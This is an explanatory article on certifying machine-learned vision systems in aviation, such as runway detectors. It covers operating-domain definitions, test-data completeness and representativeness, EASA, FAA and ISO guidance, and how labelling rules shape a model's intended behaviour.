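# Certifying learned vision systems: intended behaviour, operating conditions and test data coverage

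## What has to be shown before a learned vision system can be certified?

Certification is the process in which a public authority confirms that a product meets the safety rules for its type before it enters service. In civil aviation, the authority may be the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example. The organisation seeking approval, called the applicant, is usually the maker of an aircraft or a piece of equipment. It must supply the evidence, and the authority judges whether it is enough.

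A learned vision system consists of a camera and machine-learning software that interprets its pictures. An algorithm trains the software by adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs match a large collection of examples. Driver-assistance systems in cars already rely on such software, but aviation has held back. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reports that commercial aircraft at that time carried no AI components, even in the entertainment system. Certification is difficult in large part because the established kind of evidence starts from written requirements, and nobody knows how to write all the requirements for vision.

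### How conventional software earns approval

Engineers first list the aircraft's functions, assign each to a system, and assess what would happen if the function failed or misled the crew. They rate the severity of the outcome from no safety effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic. This rating and any backup in the design determine a design assurance level (DAL), from E, the least strict, to A, the strictest. The level sets how much evidence the applicant must provide.

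Luettig and colleagues describe a small neural network that recognises the type of LED on a socket from the way its voltage changes with current. In cabin lighting, failure to recognise an LED has no safety effect, because the emergency lights still work, and the function is assigned DAL D. When the same network is used in emergency lighting, that failure is classed as hazardous and the function is assigned DAL A.

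Certifying the software itself depends on a functional specification. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by the NASA researcher Goodloe, gives the usual form: a program S is correct if, whenever the starting conditions ψ hold and S runs, S ends in a state where the requirements φ hold. For a low-fuel warning, ψ could be "the tank sensor works" and φ could be "the lamp glows exactly when less than 500 kg of fuel remains". A tester can then tell whether the lamp is right or wrong for every possible reading.

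Developers trace each requirement through the design to the code, and testers measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical software, the guideline DO-178C specifies modified condition/decision coverage. Among other things, the tests must reach every entry and exit point and produce every outcome of each decision and of each condition within it. If tests written from the requirements do not execute a branch, either a requirement is missing or the branch does something nobody asked for.

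### Why images stand in for requirements

Now let φ be "the output box encloses the runway". Pilots understand this requirement, but programmers cannot turn it into a rule about pixels. From a few miles away, a runway and a stretch of motorway both look like small grey quadrilaterals. Rain makes the runway reflect the sky, and snow hides its edges. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, given gigabytes of bird photographs, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises the same problem for a car in an image. Perception lacks what Goodloe calls an "actionable specification", a requirement that engineers can refine into a precise, checkable form.

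So developers instead mark the runway in thousands of images, and the learning algorithm fits a model to these examples. Data, rather than instructions, then determine the system's behaviour. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, counts this among the basic differences from classical software.

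The images thus serve as part of the specification. As the National Academies point out, a specification made of data is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an image "between" two training images should get an answer between their answers. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way.

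Code coverage loses most of its value too. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a few images exercise nearly all of the code. A common substitute is to choose tests that activate every neuron, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

It is only part of the specification, though. The applicant can still write down what the system must output, how far off the box may be, how often the system may miss, and in which conditions all this holds. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) says only that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe *fully* through requirements. Goodloe is stricter, concluding that engineers should concentrate on learned systems that have actionable specifications, such as collision avoidance, and treat perception as a research problem.

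The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. In the concept paper on machine learning that EASA published in March 2024, the agency said that it would at first accept no learned components with items at level A or B. (A proposed new issue, wider in scope, was open for comment until 12 August 2026, as EASA (2026) announced.)

### A camera that finds the runway

Runway detection has become a standard test case for these questions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the task, in which a camera on the aircraft takes pictures during landing, a learned model finds the runway in each picture, and other software computes the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. The model has to locate only one kind of object.

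Developers divide the labelled images for such a model into three sets. The training data fix the model's internal numbers. The validation data help the team choose between variants, for instance how many layers the network should have. The test data stay locked away until the model is finished, and then show how well it does on images that played no part in making it. (The name "validation" invites confusion, because in systems engineering it means checking that the product is the right one for its purpose.)

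Randomly assigning images to the training and test sets is not enough to keep the two sets independent. Two frames taken a second apart on the same approach are nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can score well by memorizing. One remedy, used in the runway study, is to assign whole runways to each set instead of single images.

EASA defines operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) comprises the conditions in which the whole system should work, including abnormal and emergency ones. The operational design domain (ODD) refines this for the learned component, as a set of operating parameters with their ranges, distributions and dependencies. For a landing aid, the OD might include approaches to paved runways by day and night with a stated minimum visibility. The ODD would have to express that as parameters such as distance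 to the runway, angle off the centreline, camera tilt and sun position. Dependencies matter because not every combination of values makes sense. On a standard three-degree descent, the aircraft loses about 320 feet per nautical mile, so the range of heights that belongs in the ODD changes with distance to the runway.

In road-vehicle standards, the ODD applies to the driving system as a whole, and the runway study also defines its ODD at system level. Two of its conditions are that the runway is fully visible and that the aircraft is within the approach cone of only one runway. Of the 12,212 training images in LARD, a public dataset of runway images, only 7,868 (about 64%) fell inside this ODD. The rest may still be useful for training, but even a large, well-made dataset of the right kind of object does not necessarily match the intended operating conditions.

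### Four claims that depend on one another

To get from a pile of images to an approval, the applicant has to defend four claims:

1. The intended behaviour is right: a system that did exactly what the written statement describes would be safe.
2. The list of operating conditions is complete.
3. The test dataset covers the list.
4. Performance on the test dataset carries over to operation.

They correspond roughly to two of the properties that a working group with NASA and the FAA proposed for any certified product. "Intent" means that the defined behaviour matches the desired one, and "correctness" means that the implementation meets the definition under foreseeable operating conditions. For conventional software, showing correctness is largely a matter of checking the code against the requirements. For a learned model, it also depends on a list of operating conditions and a set of images,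 and an error in any of these undermines the case for correctness.

Suppose the written statement asks for a box around "a runway". At an airport with two parallel runways, the model boxes the left one while the aircraft is cleared for the right, and under that statement the answer counts as correct. The system could then reliably lead aircraft to the wrong runway, even if the list of conditions is complete, the images cover it and the performance carries over perfectly. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which extends the dataset to airports with several runways, notes that the literature has not clearly defined the ODD for detecting more than one. The earlier study avoids the ambiguity by including a single runway in its list of conditions, which is legitimate as long as something else keeps the system from being used where that condition doesn't hold.

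A gap in the list is harder to notice. The list might name distance, angles, sun position and visibility but omit snow on the ground because nobody thought of it. A picture of a snow-covered runway, taken from a permitted distance and angle in good visibility, then lies within every listed range and counts as inside the ODD. EASA calls such an input a "novelty" because it would be outside the ODD if the missing parameter were included. The test team can fill every range on the list with images and get an excellent score without a single image of snow. Because they measure coverage against the list, more of the same checking will not reveal the missing parameter.

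In the reverse case, the behaviour and conditions are well described but the dataset is poor. For example, the applicant lists "low sun straight ahead" but gathers only pictures taken around midday, so the test score doesn't measure how the model performs on an approach into the setting sun. The National Academies observe that learning methods favour common cases and make more mistakes in less common ones, so the model is often weakest in the conditions that are hard to photograph.

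Finally, the dataset may cover everything and still give misleading results. Suppose every test image comes from a simulator, including those with low sun and snow, while the real camera vibrates behind a wet windscreen. If the model relies on the crisp edges the simulator draws around tarmac, it will pass every test and fail in the air. Models do pick up such accidental cues. The National Academies cite a model for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. If the dataset has a flaw of this kind, the work on behaviour, conditions and coverage supports claims only about simulated landings.

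### Completeness and representativeness

"The test dataset covers the list" can mean two things, and achieving one can make the other harder to achieve. In EASA's definitions, a dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the ODD, by the standard set in the applicant's own data quality requirements. It is representative if the distribution of its key characteristics is similar to that of the real inputs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate checks and notes that existing guidance does not specify how to quantify either.

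For an operator that makes one landing in a hundred at night, a test dataset of 10,000 approach images with 100 night landings would be representative in this respect. Yet a model that missed the runway in every night image could still score 99% overall. Scoring the night images separately would reveal that failure, but 100 images are too few to reliably reveal a lower miss rate. If the model's true miss rate at night were 2%, there would be about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no misses in 100 independent images. If those images must also cover five bands of distance and four kinds of weather, each combination gets an average of five.

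Adding night images until they make up half the dataset fixes this but distorts the average miss rate. Suppose the model misses 0.1% of runways by day and 5% by night. Its unweighted miss rate on this dataset would be 2.55%. If night images make up 1% of those seen in operation, its operational miss rate would be 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.15%. An analyst who knows the true proportions of day and night images can calculate the operational rate by weighting the two results.

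Matching the proportions one parameter at a time can also leave combinations of conditions missing. If 1% of real approaches happen at night and 2% in fog, a dataset can reproduce both figures without a single image of fog at night. EASA calls a rare value of one parameter an edge case, and a combination of two or more rare values a corner case. Stefani and colleagues therefore check the distribution of each parameter first and then the combinations. When combinations are missing, they add data and repeat both checks, because every addition changes the proportions.

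Showing that a dataset is representative is often difficult because the true proportions are unknown. Delseny and colleagues state that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The problem is worse for images, because raw pixels offer no meaningful scale for comparing one collection with another. They conclude that engineers can detect some unrepresentative image datasets but cannot guarantee in advance that a dataset is representative. They also report a proposal, very controversial within their own group, to require representativeness only of the test dataset. The objection is that engineers would then discover weak training data late and lose one level of verification.

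## What do regulators and standards ask of the applicant?

In late 2026, an applicant asking how much test data a runway detector needs would find a European concept paper, a set of proposed rules, an unfinished industry standard and, in the United States, at least one agreement about a single product. The concept paper (Issue 2, March 2024) covers operating conditions and data in detail, and European applicants can already use it.

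### The European objectives

EASA says in the foreword to Issue 2 that the document is not "definitive or detailed guidance". It takes effect project by project, for example when EASA refers to it in a Certification Review Item, the document in which the authority and the applicant settle a question that the existing rules don't answer. EASA has handled applications from several manufacturers this way, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority drew on the same framework for its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, on the grounds that the specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for learned systems.

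Each objective in Issue 2 describes what the applicant should achieve. Below the objective, EASA usually adds an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of achieving it that the agency expects to accept. In the table, "AI/ML constituent" is EASA's name for the learned component, including the data processing around the model. "DQRs" are data quality requirements.

| Objective | EASA's wording | What it means for a runway camera |
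|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | "define the set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD" | List distance, angles, sun position, image blur and so on, and trace them to the conditions for the whole landing aid where these have a counterpart |
| DA-04 | "capture the DQRs for all data required for training, testing, and verification" | Write checkable requirements for images and labels, such as how closely a box must fit the runway |
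| DM-08 | "confirm the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets" | Reconsider the ODD, and check that the test images cover all of it |
| LM-16 | "confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete" | Show, among other things, how the model performs across every pair of parameters, such as distance and sun height |

Under DA-03, the ODD can be narrower than the operational domain. If the model does badly in heavy rain, the applicant may limit the component to lighter rain, even though the landing aid has to cope with both. In exceptional cases, EASA also allows an ODD wider than the operational domain, where the wider range improves the model. It suggests that the applicant could stop refining the ODD once the model meets its performance requirements. That is reasonable if something else detects heavy rain and takes over, and DA-02, a separate objective, calls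 for requirements on monitoring the ODD. Without such a safeguard, a developer could keep narrowing the ODD until the model passed its tests.

EASA's objective DA-07 calls for "appropriate subject matter experts" to review whether the list of parameters is complete. They should check the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies, including conditions described in words, such as the weather or the time of year. The reassessment under DM-08 gives the team another chance to find omissions at the end of the process. Both steps depend on someone noticing that a condition, such as snow on the ground, is missing from the list.

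The data quality requirements under DA-04 cover the data's origin, labelling, resolution, protection against corruption, completeness and representativeness, as well as the independence of the datasets. EASA started from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. Much of it carries over to image data, since an engineer can measure the resolution of an image or check whether a file has changed. Completeness is harder to carry over, because engineers can find what is missing from a navigation database by comparing it with the official list of runways, but they have no such list of the ways a runway can look.

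EASA says it could relax the independence requirement for low-criticality applications, for example by accepting some overlap between the training and test datasets. But in its means of compliance for checking datasets (DM-07), it says that for safety-related applications the test dataset should share no data points with the training or validation datasets. An applicant hoping to use the concession would be wise to agree this with EASA first.

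Discussing completeness in the same passage on checking datasets, EASA says that reliable information about how conditions are distributed within the ODD is hard to get. Citing the research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), it concludes that each case needs its own assessment with several methods and, usually, "extensive expert work and expert judgement". It also says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. This guidance discourages test datasets made entirely in a simulator but does not prohibit them.

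DM-08 and LM-16 are part of what EASA calls "verification of verification", in which the applicant checks whether its own checks were adequate. The most specific wording is in the means of compliance. For DM-08, these include checking that the test images cover "the whole ODD" and are complete and representative to "the necessary level". For LM-16, they include evaluating the model's performance with "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", which EASA repeats for the finished component under another objective, IMP-12.

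The two kinds of coverage are easy to confuse. DM-08 is about which images exist, and LM-16 is about where the applicant has evaluated the model. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, so an evaluation by pairs is manageable. It would include fog at night but could leave out fog at night on a wet runway, which combines three parameters. The phrase "the whole ODD" could be read as including that combination, depending on what level of completeness is "necessary". (How to measure either kind of coverage is a large subject in itself.)

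EASA warns that changing the data or the training after the test exposes a weakness may invalidate the test dataset. The applicant may then have to collect and label a new one.

### From guidance to European law

EASA took the first formal step towards rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported, allows "controlled experimentation" where the risk is lower. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation was to last three months. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A second notice was to follow in 2026 to carry the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. That step is a big one because the terms of reference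 for the rulemaking list regulations from pilot licensing to aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications. When EASA summarised its work for Asia-Pacific aviation directors in September 2026, it listed the first notice but not the second.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The draft adds advanced automation, in which a person may not be present during the operation. It also covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft treats the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output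 to a rule can at least show that it occurred within the declared conditions. The essay is weak evidence of EASA's views, but the idea fits Issue 2 well. An applicant who cites DA-04, DM-08 or the other Issue 2 numbers should also cite the issue, since a later one may change the numbering or the wording.

The November proposal is EASA's response to the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and test datasets for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The datasets must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system, for instance its geography.

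Article 10 applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components, so the maker of a runway camera will have to meet Article 10's requirements as those rules state them. Articles 107 and 109 do much the same for motor vehicles.

According to a November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, published by the Council of the EU, most provisions on high-risk systems were then due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for safety components of regulated products. The Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Anyone directly subject to Article 10 needs to check which dates are now in force.

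### The joint industry standard

Under DA-03, EASA expects the definition of the ODD parameters to come from "relevant industry standards", without naming one. An obvious candidate is ED-324, also called ARP6983, which a joint committee of the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing. Regulators can accept such a document as a means of compliance, as EASA and the FAA both do with DO-178C for conventional software.

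EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's page, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gives an earlier planned publication date, June 2026. At the time of the presentation, the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The supporting information and the guidance on use cases have a target of mid-2027.

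The first issue will apply only to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service. The highest permitted assurance level is C, which fits EASA's decision not to accept levels A and B at first. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft, the applicant sets requirements for the learned component, defines quality criteria for the data, and verifies the datasets against their requirements. This resembles EASA's process. The committee's presentation also mentions requirements on data quality but does not mention the ODD, so it does not show whether the standard will include the parameters that EASA hopes to get from industry.

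According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both EASA and the FAA have reservations about the standard. EASA worries that it will come too late for the agency's rulemaking, and insists that it cover air traffic management as well as aircraft. The FAA objects to the emphasis on how a model is developed, and wants more evaluation of the model used in flight.

### The American approach, one application at a time

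That objection reflects how the FAA works. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the agency calls for using existing certification processes where they are adequate and learning from individual projects. An applicant with something new uses the "issue paper" process to agree with the FAA on a means of compliance for that product.

Bezzecchi and colleagues give the example of a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. (Cofer, a co-author, works for Collins.) The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could show compliance. The function is at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

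This shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, though it's a weak precedent for vision. When a network replaces an algorithm, engineers can run the algorithm to find the right answer for as many inputs as they like, but no such algorithm exists for pictures of runways.

The FAA has described six characteristics for applicants in general in meetings with industry: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and data completeness. Applicants should turn these into requirements and show that the deployed system meets them. Data completeness means that the valid range of inputs "must be covered with modeling data". This is fairly clear for altitude advice. For a camera, the "valid values" would be every picture it could take within the ODD, so the applicant again has to describe those pictures through operating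 parameters and decide how finely to divide them.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The FAA also sponsored a more general attempt to define what any approval needs. It began with a workshop in December 2015 and led to three "Overarching Properties", which Holloway (2019) explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. The properties are meant to be sufficient for an authority to approve any product that has all three. They have no legal force, and Holloway says that the document is not official guidance.

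Intent requires that "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete", judged "with respect to the desired behavior". The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints of everyone with a stake in the product, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of these needs and constraints. The landing aid lacks Intent because its written record specifies only "a runway", which leads it to box the wrong one of two parallel runways.

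Correctness is the property that "the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior", with the qualification "under foreseeable operating conditions". The implementation is the hardware or software up for approval. Foreseeable operating conditions are the external and internal conditions of use, "encompassing all known normal and abnormal conditions". Snow is known to pilots and airport staff, so it counts as foreseeable even if the development team forgot it. Because the definition is limited to known conditions, it would exclude a visual effect that nobody has yet encountered, perhaps from a new kind of runway lighting.

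Innocuity requires that "any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior" have "no unacceptable impact", meaning no impact that compromises the safety assessment. In conventional software, such a part might be a leftover function. In a neural network, it is hard to identify because the same weights that put a box around a runway can also put one around a motorway, so engineers have to look for unwanted behaviour instead.

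The applicant must have a record of the foreseeable operating conditions before it can show any of this. However, it may assume without justification that its stakeholders "have the knowledge to express the desired behavior", as long as it states the assumption. That assumption seems harmless for a fuel warning, but making it for vision ignores much of the difficulty that Goodloe described with the hummingbird.

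Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, list several trials of the properties on learned systems. In one of them, a neural network monitored the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The analysts established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent and Correctness, because of limits in how representative the data were. Even without a camera, then, the data proved to be the obstacle. (How to build a full argument on the three properties is a separate matter.)

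### What the road-vehicle standards add

Car makers use a family of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise without a fault, because the system is not good enough for the situation or its specification left something out. Daw and Holloway see ISO 21448 as the counterpart of Innocuity, though it also bears on the list of operating conditions.

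ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and then show that the risk remaining from unknown ones is acceptably low. This requirement goes further than the definition of Correctness, which covers only known conditions. Meeting it is also much harder to demonstrate, because the evidence has to include a search for scenarios that nobody has listed. The developer sets the acceptance criteria and has to justify them.

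ISO 34503 (2023) provides a taxonomy for the operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system under three headings: scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Snow appears both as weather and as a condition of the road surface, so a developer who works through the taxonomy at least has to decide what to do about it. DA-03's reference to industry standards presupposes this kind of help. However, the taxonomy describes the conditions for a whole vehicle and has no place for details such as the contrast of a particular camera.

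ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, is the closest match to EASA's data objectives. ("PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement behind it.) It gives a dataset its own life cycle, in which the developer writes requirements for the dataset, designs and collects it, verifies and validates it, analyses how its flaws could lead to unsafe behaviour, and maintains it afterwards. The safety analysis is a useful addition to a list like DA-04's because the team has to work out which gaps in the data would be dangerous. For example, missing pictures of a runway in low sun matter more than missing pictures of one unusual shade of tarmac.

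### Who decides what is enough

EASA asks for "the necessary level" of completeness, the AI Act for data that are "sufficiently representative", and the FAA for a range of inputs that the data cover. None of these phrases specifies a measure or a threshold. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA also does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives.

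This gives applicants a lot of freedom. Suppose two applicants have the same ten operating parameters, and every combination of values is possible. The first divides each parameter into three bands and wants at least one image for each combination of bands from any two parameters, so a well-chosen set of 27 images is enough. The second divides each parameter into ten bands and wants 100 images per combination. Each pair of parameters has 100 combinations, so this applicant needs at least 10,000 images. Both can truthfully write that their test dataset covers all pairs of ODD parameters.

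No authority is likely to accept the 27 images, but it would have to reject them on judgement, since the phrase "all pairs" doesn't rule them out. There is good reason to leave the number of bands open, because a fixed number for every product would be wasteful in some cases and unsafe in others. Three bands may be plenty for a parameter that hardly affects the image, but far too few for distance, which greatly changes how large the runway appears.

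So the applicant has to propose the bands, the number of images and the required performance, and persuade the authority that they suit the function and its risks. In its guidance on representativeness, EASA tells applicants to first set the requirements for choosing and checking a method, to avoid "a posteriori justification or confirmation bias". The same applies to coverage, because an applicant that chooses its bands after counting its images can make them wide enough to hide every gap.

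## How can the intended behaviour be specified when the system learns from examples?

Each test image needs a correct answer to compare with the model's. For a runway detector, someone has to decide the correct answer when a hill hides half the runway, or when the airport has closed the runway and painted a cross on it. Engineers settle such questions for conventional software in written requirements, but with a learned system they settle many of them while labelling images, sometimes without noticing.

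### From what people want to what testers can check

The Intent property requires the defined intended behaviour, which is a written record, to match the desired behaviour, which Holloway describes as the stakeholders' collective understanding of what they need. Matching the two is difficult even without machine learning, because people rarely think through what they want in every case.

In the University of York's *The importance of intent*, Rob Ashmore of the British defence laboratory Dstl gives the example of thrust reversers. These redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, and should be available only on the ground. An engineer might define "on the ground" as weight on both main wheel struts, measured by a switch on each. But a broken switch would then disable the reversers, so the engineer might also accept weight on one strut if its wheel is spinning fast enough. This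 definition also fails if a crosswind landing puts weight on only one strut and its wheel slides on a wet runway instead of spinning.

The engineer finds each of these cases by asking what the requirement is for. A team developing a runway detector can do the same. Ashmore suggests asking how the training data represent each case and how the tests address it.

The answers must also take a form that a tester can measure. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, start from a car that must identify pedestrians near a crossing "in their correct position". For a network that draws boxes, they translate this into a requirement that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. Their other examples include locating a feature to within 5 pixels and detecting people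 with an accuracy of at least 0.93, across a defined range of lighting and in any pose.

A testable requirement can still be wrong. If 95% of the test images contain no people and "accuracy" means the share of images judged correctly, a model that never reports anyone scores 0.95 and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, and note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30. They suggest first checking requirements in simulation, using a component that meets them. In this example, simulating a detector that never reports anyone would expose the flaw the first time it encountered a crossing with people on it.

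### A written statement for a runway detector

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system for small aircraft that the Swiss company Daedalean developed and flew in a joint project with the FAA. Once the pilot or flight plan has selected a runway, the system gives the aircraft's position relative to that runway and its deviation from the planned descent path. Each output comes with an uncertainty and a validity flag.

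The team sets numerical limits on distance, angles, visibility and the height of the sun. It also lists what the system is not meant to do, such as choose between parallel runways or guide the aircraft through touchdown. The runway markings must be clearly visible, "e.g. not covered by snow", which limits on distance and angle would not cover. A person or a system must still detect the snow in flight.

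It is harder to specify how closely the box must fit. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, describe a system with three stages. First, a detector draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the picture around that box. The second stage finds the runway's four corners, and in the third, conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. Cappi and colleagues require the box to include the complete runway "with a margin of x pixels on each side", but they don't give a value for x.

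No single value of x works well for the whole approach. The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so a runway 45 metres wide measures about 7 pixels across from 6,000 metres away and about 140 from 280 metres. A margin of 5 pixels on each side more than doubles the width of the box at the far end of the approach but adds only 7% at the near end. A margin of 10% would suit the near end, but at the far end it is less than a pixel, which is probably finer than anyone can label. A slightly large box mostly adds background, whereas a box that cuts off a corner removes something the second stage needs.

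The table gives a complete statement for the detection function, which consists of the network and the ordinary software that selects among the boxes it outputs. The operating limits follow Balduzzi and colleagues. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Output | For each image, one box around the runway selected for landing, or "no valid runway". The pilot or flight plan supplies the selection. |
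| Tolerance | The box contains all four corners. On each side, the margin is at most 5 pixels or 10% of the runway's size in that direction, whichever is larger. |
| Permitted failure rate | In each listed band of distance and light: a missing or badly fitting box in at most 1 image in 100, and a box around anything other than the selected runway in at most 1 in 100,000. |
| Conditions | Distance 0.3 to 2 nautical miles; vertical angle 2.5 to 8 degrees; less than 5 degrees to either side; sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon; visibility over 4 km; hard surface with visible markings; whole runway in view. |
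| No valid answer | If the runway is closed, partly hidden or out of view, or a condition does not hold, output "no valid runway". If this lasts one second, the landing aid withdraws its guidance and alerts the pilot. |

The two failure rates differ because a miss in one image matters little if the next image arrives a fraction of a second later, while a box around a taxiway could steer the aircraft towards it. A rate per image is not enough, because successive images are nearly identical and misses tend to come in runs. The applicant would also need to limit how often guidance drops out during an approach.

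In a real project, engineers would have to derive these rates from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft function. Cappi and colleagues leave that derivation out of their paper, calling such work "non trivial". But they insist that any restrictions on the task be negotiated with the system's designers. They restricted their own task to one runway because a detector on its own could hardly pick the right one of two. The designers then have to either accept a landing aid that doesn't work at many large airports or provide another way to select the runway.

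### Labelling rules as part of the specification

Developers train the model on labels, and testers use labels to score it. If the written requirement is to detect the selected runway but the annotators box every runway, the model will learn to box every runway and will score higher in testing for doing so. The instructions to annotators therefore need the same review as the written requirements.

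For a half-hidden runway, the annotator could box the visible part, estimate the full outline, or mark the image as having no valid answer. The first version of the *LARD* dataset (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) labels a runway by the pixel positions of its four corners. A hidden corner makes that label unstable, so the dataset restricts the task to runways in full view. This keeps the labels clean but doesn't specify what the model should do when a runway is partly hidden. A model trained without such examples may still draw a box around a half-hidden runway with high confidence. If the system should report "no valid runway" instead, the developer needs training images with that label or a separate check that rejects such images.

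The right labelling rule depends on what the label is for. Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which annotators record a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the road. This rule suits a car that has to avoid people, but it would be a poor choice for counting them.

An annotator may know that a runway is closed even when the image doesn't show it. Balduzzi and colleagues state that their system must not mistake a closed runway for an open one. But with the *LARD 2.0* camera settings, a painted closure cross 20 metres long would be only about a quarter of a pixel high when seen from 2 nautical miles away on a three-degree descent. If annotators label that runway "closed" because they looked it up, no model can learn the distinction from the cross, and it might instead memorise the airport's surroundings. The specification should take this information from another source,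 such as an up-to-date list of open runways.

For airports with several runways, *LARD 2.0* labels each runway by geometry. A runway is "In ODD" if the aircraft is inside its approach cone, which reaches 3 degrees to either side of the centreline. It is "Extended ODD" if a value lies outside the normal range but within twice the limit. If an aircraft is lined up with the left of two parallel runways 300 metres apart and is cleared to land there, the right-hand runway is wrong throughout the approach, but its label changes with distance. At 6,000 metres, the aircraft is 2.9 degrees off the right-hand runway's centreline, so both runways are "In ODD". At 5,000 metres, the angle is 3.4 degrees and the right-hand runway becomes "Extended ODD". By 2,500 metres, it is outside both categories.

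Changing the labelling rule can also change which model looks better. *LARD 2.0* compares a detector trained only on "In ODD" runways with one trained on both categories. It scores the same set of boxes from each detector under two labelling rules, using mean average precision. This measure runs from 0 to 1, rewards well-fitting boxes around the labelled runways and penalises extra ones. When only "In ODD" runways counted as correct, the first detector scored 0.697 and the second 0.627. When both categories counted, the first scored 0.650 and the second 0.694.

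The team addresses this with a score that counts whichever "Extended ODD" runways give the detector the best result. This is much like accepting either answer in borderline cases. The score is reasonable for comparing research models, but before using it, an applicant would have to show that a box around a neighbouring runway does no harm.

The rules should also cover how annotators resolve disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labelled eye images first by majority vote and then by discussing cases until they agreed. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the agreed labels than against the majority-vote labels.

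### The runway alignment system studied by GE

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report by GE researchers for the FAA, tests how far written requirements can specify intended behaviour in practice. Its example is a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centreline after touchdown. The researchers assume the system must meet design assurance level A, the strictest level, so that it will be a demanding test of their assurance arguments.

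The design has cameras on the nose and both wings. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, where a filter rejects unusual images and a neural network estimates two values from the rest. The lateral position d is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the heading angle θ is the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the centreline. The flight management system compares the three sets of values and sends steering commands to the autopilot. A human may supervise, but the authors also consider an aircraft without a human supervisor.

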